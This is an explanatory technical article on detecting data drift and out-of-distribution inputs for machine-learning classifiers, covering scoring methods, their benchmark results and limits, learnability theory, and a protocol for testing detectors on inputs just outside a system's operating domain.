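Reducing the inputs to a short list of numbers can remove the change before any test is run. Many different inputs produce the same numbers, so Rabanser and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct a shift that leaves them unchanged. They thought this unlikely unless someone did it on purpose. In the X-ray results, however, the output test often missed ordinary changes of scanner and patient mix. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that two-sample tests on software samples can also give different results depending on how the samples are represented. A pass therefore means only that the test detected no change in the chosen numbers.

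Small batches make even that conclusion weak. Suppose again that the reference data split 50/50 and the true split is now 70/30. A test at the 0.05 level will detect this large change only about a quarter of the time with 20 cases in each sample, and about 84% of the time with 100. Ba advises teams to decide in advance on the smallest drift that would matter, and to treat a pass as uninformative if the test would detect that drift less than 80% of the time. He also shows that below a certain number of reference cases, no amount of new data will make up for the shortage, because the uncertainty about the old distribution remains.

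Rare unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect because they barely change a batch's statistics. If 1% of the inputs are of a new kind and the others are unchanged, the true gap between the two distributions in a KS test cannot exceed 0.01, however unusual the new inputs are. For a gap of that size to be significant, each sample would need nearly 37,000 values. By the time a team had collected that many, the model would have answered several hundred inputs of the new kind. Rabanser and colleagues reached a similar view from their trials with 10% altered pictures, and suggested that methods for finding individual outliers might suit such cases better.

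No label-free test can detect concept drift that leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. Testing the model's outputs does not help, because they depend only on the inputs. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which customers in arrears will repay. Inflation or higher interest rates may leave those customers less able to pay while everything the bank records about them stays the same. PSI, KS and MMD would detect no change, and the bank would learn of it only when customers missed their repayments.

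## Scoring whether a single input is unfamiliar

Batch tests tend to miss rare unfamiliar inputs, so a system that should decline to answer them needs an out-of-distribution (OOD) score for each input before it answers. Most OOD scores use a classifier the team has already trained, so they need no retraining or examples of unfamiliar inputs. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark built from mislabelled photographs, compares 21 of these scores and groups them by which of the network's outputs they use.

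### Features, logits and probabilities

A neural-network classifier turns an input into an answer in three steps. Its layers first reduce the input x to a list of features, h(x), which often has hundreds or thousands of entries. In an image classifier, one feature might be large when there is fur in the picture and another when there are wheels. The last layer then adds up the features, using a different set of weights for each class. These weighted sums are the logits, z₁ to z_K for K classes. Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which serve as the probabilities of the classes:

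pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zᵢ)

The simplest score is the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). A low MSP counts as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives the logits (8, 1, 0). Their exponentials are 2,981, 2.7 and 1, so the MSP is 2,981/2,984.7, or about 0.999. For the logits (2, 1.9, 1.8), the exponentials are 7.39, 6.69 and 6.05, and the MSP is 7.39/20.12, or about 0.37, which is close to the three-class minimum of one third.

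The energy score uses the logits directly:

E(x) = −T × ln Σ exp(zᵢ/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that is usually 1. A higher energy means a less familiar input. The two examples have energies of −ln 2,984.7 = −8.00 and −ln 20.12 = −3.00, so the second input is less familiar by both scores.

The scores can also disagree. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so (2, −5, −6) gives the same MSP of 0.999 as (8, 1, 0). But the energy of (2, −5, −6) is −2.00, so by that score it is more unfamiliar than either example. Its logits are all low, meaning the network detected little evidence for any class, and softmax discards that information.

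Other scores go back a step further, to the features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the centre of the nearest class:

M(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

μ_c is the average feature list of the training examples in class c, and Σ is now the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. Dividing by it gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar inputs vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the class centre is at (0, 0). An input at (2, 0) scores 2²/2² = 1, while one at (0, 2) scores 2²/0.5² = 16, although both are 2 units from the centre in ordinary distance.

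The nearest-neighbour distance does without class centres. It is the ordinary distance from the input's features to those of the k-th closest training example:

N(x) = ‖h(x) − h(x₍ₖ₎)‖

Scoring an input by its distance to the nearest training examples suits classes whose examples form several separate clumps, because the class average may lie in an empty region between them. But the team must store the training features and search them for every new input.

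A score needs a threshold before it can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention of setting the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, which requires only familiar data and makes the false alarm rate 5%. The miss rate is the share of unfamiliar (OOD) inputs that also pass. Researchers call it FPR95, for "false positive rate", because in this literature a positive is an input accepted as familiar.

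### Results on adjacent and far inputs

Hassan and colleagues tested a range of scores on classifiers trained on ImageNet. They used five collections of far inputs, including textures, scenes, and photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist website, and three collections of adjacent inputs, which are harder to distinguish from ImageNet. The table gives average results for one modern network, ConvNeXt-B.

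| Score | AUROC, far | AUROC, adjacent | Missed, far | Missed, adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.74 | 0.62 | 78% | 88% |
| Energy | 0.87 | 0.72 | 50% | 81% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.87 | 0.75 | 67% | 84% |
| DAVIS with nearest neighbour | 0.90 | 0.77 | 39% | 71% |

DAVIS, which Hassan and colleagues propose, changes the features but not the scoring method. Image networks usually compute each feature at many positions and keep only the average, so a feature that is strong in one spot can look the same as one that is weak everywhere. DAVIS adds a multiple of the standard deviation across positions to the average, which keeps some information about this variation. On another network, Swin-B, it reached an AUROC of 0.92 on far inputs and 0.82 on adjacent ones. It had the best average AUROC on both kinds of input for both networks, but on ConvNeXt-B it still accepted 71% of the adjacent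 inputs.

Performance varies between collections much more than the averages show. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports that on one ImageNet classifier, ViM, a score that combines features with logits, missed 3% of the iNaturalist photographs but 73% of those in SSB-hard, a collection of categories close to ImageNet's own. Among the scores listed, GEN, a refinement of the softmax scores, had the best AUROC on SSB-hard, at 0.81. The gap can be much smaller on simpler tasks. In the CIFAR-10 results in *Mining the Shadows* (2026), MSP had an AUROC of 0.88 on adjacent inputs and 0.91 on far ones, and Mahalanobis distance had 0.84 and 0.90.

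Choosing a detector by its results on far inputs can make detection of adjacent inputs worse. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a score based on distances to stored centres in feature space. The score brought large gains on far inputs, especially textures, but did worse than plain MSP on the adjacent inputs in SSB-hard with two standard ImageNet networks, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on one and 0.66 against 0.71 on the other.

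The choice of network matters as much as the choice of score. Hassan and colleagues found that SCALE, which rescales the features before computing the energy, had an AUROC of 0.95 on far inputs with the older ResNet-50 network. With the newer Swin-B its AUROC was 0.29, which means that, given one familiar and one unfamiliar input, it usually rated the unfamiliar one as more familiar. They attribute such failures to differences in how the newer networks normalise and transform their features. A published AUROC is therefore a guide only for the same kind of network, and a team has to retest the score when it changes the model.

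*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem across datasets, where a score that does well on one can do poorly on another. Of 13 older scores, ASH had the lowest AUROC on CIFAR-10 (0.77) and the highest on ImageNet (0.89). Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and 0.67 on ImageNet.

FOLD is based on the observation that a network's loss bends more sharply for unfamiliar inputs when its weights change slightly. On ImageNet, a measure of this curvature was about 26,800 for familiar inputs, 46,500 for adjacent ones and 61,300 for far ones. Computing it for every input would be slow, so FOLD measures how sharply the logarithm in the energy formula bends as the features change. If the logits are varied instead, the corresponding quantity is 1 − Σ pⱼ², which is 0.0025 for the logits (8, 1, 0)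 and 0.66 for (2, 1.9, 1.8). FOLD also takes the last layer's weights into account, and it shrinks long feature lists so that the score does not vanish whenever the network is confident. In the paper that proposes FOLD, combining it with a method that caps extreme feature values gave an average AUROC of 0.879 over four familiar datasets, against 0.863 for the best older score. Those averages pool adjacent and far inputs, so they do not show how much of the gain applies to adjacent inputs, which are harder to detect.

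### The objection that these scores measure something else

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better formulas will not solve the problem. A detector should establish whether an input comes from a different distribution, but MSP and energy measure how decisively the classifier favours one of its classes, and feature distances measure how unusual the input looks in the features the classifier happened to learn. These properties often accompany unfamiliarity, but not always.

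A classifier trained only on cats and dogs learns features that distinguish the two, and its training does not require it to learn any others. If an airplane shares one of those features with dogs, the classifier may give "dog" a high probability. A photograph that shows both a cat and a dog may get a probability near one half for each, and so look unfamiliar by MSP, even though it is the kind of picture the classifier was trained on.

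Li and colleagues began with a small demonstration of the problem with features. They trained a network to classify the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The training task had not required the network to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats. MSP and energy can't fix this because they use logits, which the network computes from the same features.

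To see whether larger networks have the same problem, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a simple linear classifier on their features to tell familiar images from OOD ones, using labels that a real detector would not have. The classifier still could not fully separate the hard cases, such as those in ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs of categories outside ImageNet's thousand. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That claim is somewhat stronger than the experiment supports, since a classifier with curved boundaries might separate images that a linear one cannot. DAVIS also shows that networks hold useful information that averaging removes before the usual features are formed.

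Even when a model's features distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, a detector has to pick out the useful features from many irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues compressed the features to between 32 and 256 combinations and kept the number that worked best for each out-of-distribution (OOD) collection. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that best revealed ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs much worse, so a team can't choose the right features in advance without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

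Li and colleagues looked at both kinds of error that logit-based scores make, which are flagging familiar inputs and missing unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and the networks were much less certain about these than about others. When only these ambiguous photographs were compared with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks just as confidently as it classified real trucks. Networks trained on ImageNet were as sure about pictures of stripes as about familiar objects, so every logit-based score tested did about as well as guessing on the stripes. Across 14 networks and three OOD collections, MSP missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images at the usual false alarm rate of 5%.

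The pattern is easy to reproduce. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), shows it for a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing. The network's uncertainty is high for some digits and very low for some items of clothing.

A further experiment with text is weaker evidence. Li and colleagues used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The logit-based scores missed at least 95% of sentence pairs derived from image captions. The same three labels still apply to these pairs, so this is covariate shift, and the model's confidence may have been justified. Flagging all the pairs would have interrupted a system that could still classify them.

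*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) is the closest thing to a published reply, and its findings, which it describes as complementary, largely agree. It reports that one widely used benchmark had wrongly included a class from the training data among its OOD images. Removing that class raised an AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so some of the failures in this field are caused by faults in the test. The paper still found the same kind of gap between detectors that have seen OOD data and those that have not.

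The scores are still useful despite this objection. A score with an AUROC of 0.9 on far inputs separates them well from familiar ones, whatever it was designed to measure. But a low OOD score alone does not show that an input is familiar. A low score from MSP means that the classifier strongly prefers one of its answers, and a team needs separate evidence that this preference is associated with familiarity for the inputs the team expects.

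### Larger networks, ensembles and example outliers

MSP misses fewer unfamiliar inputs when it uses a larger network trained on more data, but it still misses many. It missed 77% of ImageNet-OOD with ResNet-50 and 56% with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the largest network that Li and colleagues tested, which was trained on internet-scale data. With that larger network, even the linear classifier trained on both kinds of features fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC. The best real detector did worse, and irrelevant features accounted for much of the difference. Combining feature and logit scores did not reliably help either. Adding Mahalanobis distance to MSP improved detection of textures for some networks, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

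Another approach is to train several networks from different random starting points and see whether they agree. Such an ensemble can distinguish two kinds of uncertainty:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

Entropy measures how spread out probabilities are. For two classes it runs from 0 bits, when one class has probability 1, to 1 bit, when both have probability one half. If two networks both give a picture 50% cat and 50% dog, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and so does each network's own, so the disagreement, which is the difference between the two, is zero. If one network is certain of a cat and the other of a dog, the average is still 50/50, but each network's entropy is 0 and the disagreement is 1 bit. An ensemble can therefore identify the photograph of both animals as ambiguous rather than unfamiliar, which answers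 part of the objection.

The networks in an ensemble disagree because limited training data allow several different solutions. Their disagreement should therefore shrink as familiar data accumulate, even though an airplane is still just as foreign to a cat-dog classifier. Li and colleagues tested this with a statistical method that represents uncertainty about the weights of the final layer. As they added training data, detection became worse and approached that of a single network. However, the experiment varied only the final layer, and networks trained separately from scratch could keep disagreeing about inputs the training data don't cover. The experiment therefore doesn't settle how quickly a full ensemble would lose its advantage.

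If a team has examples of unfamiliar inputs, it can train on them. In outlier exposure, the network learns to classify the familiar examples and also to give every class the same probability on the outliers:

training loss = average loss on familiar examples + α × average loss on outliers, with equal probabilities as the target

The weight α controls the balance. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in this way, using other small photographs as outliers. The network became better at detecting most new kinds of image, but not handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. Its accuracy on familiar pictures fell, and its accuracy on altered versions of them, such as noisy ones, fell by more than 10%. A hospital that expects new scanners might lose more from this loss of accuracy than it would gain from better detection.

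The team can instead add a class for "anything else". In one trial, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, because they resemble cups. It often failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The extra class therefore works if the team can predict what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. They might be able to do this for a factory that keeps receiving the same wrong part, but mostly can't for a self-driving car on public roads.

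### Why likelihood is not enough

Generative models learn the distribution of the inputs themselves and assign each input a likelihood, p(x). This seems to make them better suited to the task, since an unfamiliar input should have a low likelihood, but they can assign OOD images higher likelihood than familiar ones. Hassan and colleagues note that this happens with structurally simple images.

An unfamiliar input can have a higher likelihood than familiar ones. Suppose an input consists of 10,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most likely single point is the one where every number is 0, roughly the equivalent of a blank picture. But nearly all real samples lie at a distance of about 100 from that point, since 10,000 squared values averaging 1 add up to about 10,000. The blank input would therefore be unlike the familiar inputs,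 yet have a higher likelihood than any of them the model will meet.

One remedy is to flag inputs that are untypical rather than unlikely, but what counts as typical depends on what the team measures. The blank input, for example, is at an extremely unusual distance from zero, although the average of its 10,000 numbers is ordinary.

Li and colleagues also show that a better model of the familiar data can be a worse detector. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives the highest likelihood at 0, so it flags inputs far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model wrongly centred far to the left gives lower likelihoods the further right an input lies, and its AUROC is 0.92, the best possible here. The wrong model does better because the OOD inputs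 happen to lie to the right, where it gives lower likelihoods. The detector needs the ratio of p(x | OOD) to p(x), but familiar data can be used to estimate only p(x).

They found the same tension in real models. They deliberately worsened a statistical model of ImageNet features by gradually replacing its measured covariance with a matrix that treats all directions alike, and its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. A modern image generator trained on ImageNet was reasonably good at detecting iNaturalist photographs as unfamiliar but very bad at detecting textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy versions without having trained on them.

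Li and colleagues recommend that teams first decide whether they want to detect a change or cope with it. When images are noisy or come from a new hospital's scanner, a model that still answers correctly is usually better than one that flags the input. For new classes, training beforehand on many varied classes generally helps, and an extra class is worth adding if representative outliers are available. They want future methods to estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution, which requires some assumption about what that distribution might be.

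### What a detector can learn from familiar data alone

Experiments with particular scores cannot show whether some cleverer method would succeed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat this as a mathematical question. An algorithm receives n labelled examples of familiar inputs from K classes, and must return a rule h that gives each new input either one of those classes or the label "OOD". A share α of the new inputs is OOD. The algorithm receives no OOD examples and no information about α. If R_in(h) is the rule's average error on familiar inputs and R_out(h) its average error on OOD inputs, its overall error is

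R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

A case is a pair of distributions, one of familiar inputs and one of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Detection is learnable for a collection of cases if a single algorithm, given enough examples, can get as close as desired in every case to the lowest error achievable by the rules it may choose from. The same number of examples must be enough for every case.

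Fang and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the following holds for every case and every α:

lowest R_α = (1 − α) × lowest R_in + α × lowest R_out

The left side of the condition uses a single rule to classify familiar inputs and flag OOD inputs, while the right side allows a different rule for each task. The condition is needed because the training examples are the same whatever α is, so the algorithm cannot adapt its rule to α. That rule must come close to the lowest R_in when there are no OOD inputs and to the lowest R_out when nearly all inputs are OOD, so a single rule has to be nearly the best at both tasks.

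The condition fails if familiar and OOD inputs overlap. Suppose a fifth of each kind falls in a region where the two can't be told apart. A perfect classifier that never flags anything has an R_in of 0, and a rule that flags everything has an R_out of 0, so the right-hand side is 0. But any rule must treat the two kinds alike in the shared region. If half of all inputs are OOD, the rule will get at least a tenth of all inputs wrong, so the left-hand side is 0.1. Fang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs if every case is possible, unless the available rules are too limited to offer any choice about which inputs to flag. They prove a similar theorem for AUROC, so postponing the choice of threshold does not avoid the difficulty.

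This means that no detector works for every kind of unfamiliar input, however much familiar data it learns from. Where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, whether to raise a flag depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are and how serious each kind of mistake is. The training data contain neither, so somebody has to supply those numbers. Fang and colleagues point out that some adjacent inputs probably overlap with the training data, while a detector can learn to detect far inputs under suitable conditions. This fits the gap between the two AUROC columns above.

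Removing the overlap is still not enough. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that for any method there are cases without overlap in which its expected error is at least α(1 − α), where α is the share of inputs that are OOD, however many examples it receives. If 10% of inputs are OOD, that is 9%, barely better than the 10% error from accepting everything. Any finite sample fits infinitely many cases, and the gaps between the familiar examples contain OOD inputs in some of them and familiar inputs in others. A method will therefore make errors in some cases whether it accepts or flags inputs in the gaps.

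Garov and Chaudhuri nevertheless reach a more hopeful conclusion than Fang and colleagues by relaxing the definition of learnability. Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, which means that one sample size must be large enough for every case. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider non-uniform learnability, where the algorithm must eventually succeed but the number of examples it needs may depend on the distribution that produced them. Several negative results become positive under this weaker requirement.

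| Assumption about the inputs | Sample size may depend on the distribution | Sample size fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| Separated by more than a known distance | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar inputs lie within a known span |
| No overlap, and the density of one kind changes smoothly, within known limits | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar inputs lie within a known span |
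| No overlap, and familiar inputs fill a region without dents or holes | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and familiar inputs have a density | Learnable | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |

The entries describe what an assumption guarantees in the worst case, so detection may still succeed where the table says "not learnable".

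The method for separated inputs closely resembles the nearest-neighbour score. It assumes that every OOD input is more than a distance τ from every possible familiar one, so it accepts any input within τ of a training example and flags the rest. Under this assumption it never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the familiar region. The number of examples needed depends on how spread out that region is. If familiar inputs form m equally common clusters, each narrower than τ and far from the others, the detector needs about 3m examples to accept 95% of familiar inputs, which is 300 examples for 100 clusters and 30,000 for 10,000 clusters. For any particular distribution, some sample size is enough, but no single size is enough for all distributions unless m is limited.

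The result for smooth densities is more relevant to OOD inputs that lie close to familiar ones, because it doesn't require a fixed gap between the two. If the density of OOD inputs can't change abruptly and is zero wherever familiar inputs occur, it must also be very low just outside that region. A detector that accepts a small area around each training example will therefore accept few OOD inputs.

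This lets a team decide when it has enough reference data. Under the separation assumption, the team can measure the false alarm rate on held-out familiar inputs and keep collecting examples until the rate is acceptable, without needing any OOD data. But it cannot tell from familiar data whether τ is right, or whether there is any gap at all. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the features of a suitably trained network can provide the separation, and for far inputs this may often be true. In the network that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs overlapped with those of cats. A detector that accepted everything close to a familiar example would have accepted most of the dogs, no matter how many cat examples the team had collected.

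## Testing a system with inputs just outside its training domain

A team can test whether a system recognises unfamiliar inputs by giving it some and counting how many it flags. The result depends heavily on which inputs the team picks. Suppose a traffic authority has a classifier that sorts daytime photographs from roadside cameras into cars, vans, lorries and buses, and a detector that should flag anything else. The detector will probably flag pictures of handwritten digits, but a roadside camera is unlikely to photograph any. A farm tractor is a better test because tractors use roads, and they have wheels, cabs and headlights, so the classifier may label one a lorry with high confidence.

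### Why adjacent inputs are the informative ones

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, argue that inputs just outside the training domain are more likely than distant ones to cause catastrophic failures, because their features resemble those of familiar inputs. They call it unrealistic to test a classifier of everyday objects on pictures of textures. They do not measure how often deployed systems receive each kind of input, but few receive inputs from an entirely unrelated collection.

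Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 detection methods in *OpenOOD v1.5*. Methods that did better on inputs far from the training domain generally also did better on inputs just outside it, but by a smaller amount. They suggest the gain was smaller partly because earlier researchers mainly used far inputs to design and evaluate their methods.

Test inputs can also be too close to the training data. A detector that accepts a new model of van has made no mistake, because "van" is the right answer. When unfamiliar inputs overlap with familiar ones, no detector can do well on both, as Fang and colleagues proved. Karzanov and Detyniecki also have to choose a distance when they generate artificial outliers for training. They use the range between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the distances measured on familiar data, so that the outliers are neither trivially easy to detect nor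 indistinguishable from real examples.

### Writing down the operating domain

A team must describe a system's operating domain before it can choose inputs outside it. For automated driving, the standard SAE J3016 defines the domain as the conditions in which a system is specifically designed to function. These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The traffic authority might describe its system's domain as daylight, dry weather, one model of camera, roads in one country, and four types of vehicle. The team can then look for test inputs by changing any one of these conditions.

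Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, doubt that descriptions of a system's operating domain match what its model can handle. People describe roads and weather, but a neural network processes arrays of numbers, so the limits of its competence may lie where people would not expect them. Their examples include an object detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus, and the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost information about the pedestrian's path. Ryan and McDermid propose probing the trained model to find its actual domain, though they are unsure how feasible this is.

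The position paper reports no experiment of its own, but the hip-fracture detector that relied on the make of X-ray scanner is a good example of the problem. A test should therefore include changes people barely notice, such as a new image-compression setting, as well as conditions they find difficult, such as fog.

### A test protocol

1. Write down the operating domain.
2. Choose the directions in which to leave it. For the traffic classifier, these could be a new class (tractors), a new sensor or site (another model of camera), weather (fog), graded corruption (increasing blur) and a new population (vehicles in another country).
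3. Check that the test inputs and the supposedly new classes are absent from the training data.
4. Set the detector's threshold on familiar data alone, and leave it there.
5. Present test inputs at increasing distance from the training data, along with fresh familiar inputs.
6. For every input, record whether the system's answer was right and whether the detector raised a flag.
7. Report the results for each direction separately, with confidence intervals.

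The authority could set the threshold for the usual 5% false alarm rate by scoring 2,000 familiar photographs that it kept out of training. DataEval's nearest-neighbour detector sets its threshold in a similar way, from distances within the reference data. The fresh familiar inputs in step 5 then show whether the actual false alarm rate is about 5%.

Many detectors have other settings besides the threshold. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier studies chose these settings on the same test samples they used to report results, which makes the results too optimistic. Their benchmark, OpenOOD, supplies separate unfamiliar images for tuning, but a team preparing for deployment may have none. Park and colleagues instead take familiar examples and delete the logit of the correct class to imitate inputs that have no right answer. They then choose the setting that best separates the original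 examples from the altered ones. On ImageNet, their FOLD detector had an average AUROC of 0.844 when tuned this way, slightly below the 0.857 it reached when tuned on real unfamiliar images.

Testers can easily control how far a corrupted image is from the training domain. ImageNet-C, a standard collection of altered ImageNet pictures, has 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. Lohn found that accuracy often falls gradually as corruption increases, so testing at several strengths can show whether the detector starts to flag pictures before or after the classifier starts to fail.

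For new classes, the team has to judge distance in some other way, such as by deciding that a tractor is closer to a lorry than a horse is. The detector's own scores are a poor measure of distance. An earlier version of *Decodable but Not Detectable* reported that detectors fell further short of what was possible as unfamiliar inputs came closer to the training data, with a correlation of −0.79. But its measure of closeness was itself a detection score, so the measure itself produced part of the correlation. With an independent measure, the correlation was −0.035, and the paper retracts the claim.

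The team needs to record both the answer and the flag because either can mislead on its own. Suppose the authority tests 200 photographs of vehicles at each of four densities of fog, with these invented results:

| Fog | Right, accepted | Right, flagged | Wrong, flagged | Wrong, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 182 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Light | 170 | 12 | 4 | 14 |
| Medium | 120 | 30 | 22 | 28 |
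| Dense | 30 | 40 | 110 | 20 |

Wrong answers that the detector accepts are the most dangerous, because nobody gets a warning about them. Here they are most common in medium fog, because the classifier makes many more mistakes in dense fog but the detector flags most of those. The authority would have missed this if it had tested only clear weather and dense fog.

### Whether to flag inputs the system can still handle

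Suppose a classifier has four labels, one of which is "van" and none of which fits a tractor. The detector should flag a tractor because any label the classifier gives it will be wrong. A van in fog is still a van, and the classifier may recognise it. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes semantic shift, which brings new categories, from covariate shift, which changes how inputs look but not their categories, and treats the two as independent. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the foggy van.

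The disagreement affects how a team scores its results. In medium fog, the detector in the table flagged 52 of the 200 photographs. If all foggy photographs count as familiar, those are 52 false alarms, a rate of 26%. If they all count as unfamiliar, the detector caught 26% and missed 74%. If the detector should flag only the photographs the classifier gets wrong, it caught 22 of those 50 and raised false alarms on 30 of the other 150. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) cites studies that take each of these approaches.

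*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues against flagging altered inputs, because machine learning aims to produce models that work beyond their training data. Zhang and colleagues agree, arguing that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurry dog something new. They add that a system that declines to answer whenever the detector flags an input will discard correct answers.

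Current detectors do badly by this standard. Zhang and colleagues added altered pictures to the familiar inputs in their ImageNet test, including corrupted ones and artistic renditions of the same objects. The AUROC of maximum softmax probability (MSP) fell from 0.76 to 0.61 on adjacent unfamiliar inputs and from 0.85 to 0.72 on far ones. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that detectors' scores changed more in response to the corruptions in ImageNet-C than to new classes.

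The case for flagging altered inputs is that the system may get them wrong. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* gives the example of a system used at night, when the objects are familiar but performance will probably be worse. *ImageNet-OOD* describes a compromise called failure detection, which counts an altered input as familiar only if the model classifies it correctly.

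Zhang and colleagues' own results give some support to failure detection. Their network classified 76% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 54% when the test also included the altered pictures, so it must have misclassified many of those. Flagging the misclassified pictures would have prevented mistakes, but the researchers counted every such flag as a false alarm.

Failure detection suits a team that is testing one system and knows the right answers. It is less suitable for ranking detectors across different models, because the same foggy photograph may need a flag with one classifier but not with another. Better training can help with either approach. When Zhang and colleagues used a network trained with AugMix, which adds altered copies of pictures to the training data, accuracy on the enlarged test rose from 54% to 57%. The AUROC of SHE, a detector that compares features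 with stored patterns, rose from 0.61 to 0.70 on adjacent inputs.

### How many flags will be right in use

Suppose the traffic authority's detector has a false alarm rate of 5% and flags 60 of 100 tractors in the test. If the authority also tested 100 familiar photographs, the detector would flag about 5 of them, so 60 of its roughly 65 flags (92%) would be right.

Results will look very different in use because tractors are rare. If 100 of 10,000 photographs show tractors, the detector flags 60 of them and treats the other 40 as ordinary vehicles. It also wrongly flags 5% of the remaining 9,900 photographs, which is 495. Only 60 of its 555 flags, or about 11%, are therefore correct.

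| Tractors in 10,000 photographs | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 450 | 57% |
| 100 | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| 10 | 6 | about 500 | 1% |

If 1% of the photographs show tractors and the detector catches 60% of those, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.6% for half its flags to be right. But raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes the detector miss more tractors. A team should therefore estimate how common unfamiliar inputs will be before it decides whether people can check all the flags.

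With 60 catches in 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 50% to 69%. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching 100 tractors out of 100 is (1 − m)¹⁰⁰, which equals 5% when m is about 3%. A perfect score on 100 tractors is therefore still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%. To bring that limit down to 1%, the authority would need 299 catches in a row.

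These calculations assume that the test inputs are independent. A hundred photographs of the same tractor provide little evidence about other tractors. *Decodable but Not Detectable* gives a similar warning about its own results, because its 52 test settings came from only four networks. In its hardest group, the proposed check was right in three of four settings, with a 95% interval of 30% to 95%.

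An average score across different kinds of fault can hide poor detection of some of them. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on reinforcement-learning systems, which learn to choose actions by trial and error, by introducing nine kinds of fault. The best detector for each fault had an average AUROC of 0.89 across all nine, but the individual scores included 0.999 for random noise in the observations, 0.697 for delayed observations and 0.636 for a fault in how the environment responded to the system's actions. The best detector also varied from fault to fault, so a team that ran only one would get a lower average.

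### OpenOOD and its adjacent sets

Most research on detecting unfamiliar images uses shared collections, which let researchers compare methods on the same pictures. OpenOOD groups these collections into four suites, each with one familiar dataset and several unfamiliar ones:

| Familiar data | Adjacent sets | Far sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST digits, street-view house numbers, Textures, Places365 |
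| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-1K is the standard ImageNet collection of a thousand classes, and ImageNet-200 is a subset with 200 of them. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K. NINCO has only 5,879 images, but people checked them by hand to make sure they contained nothing from ImageNet-1K's classes, according to *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026).

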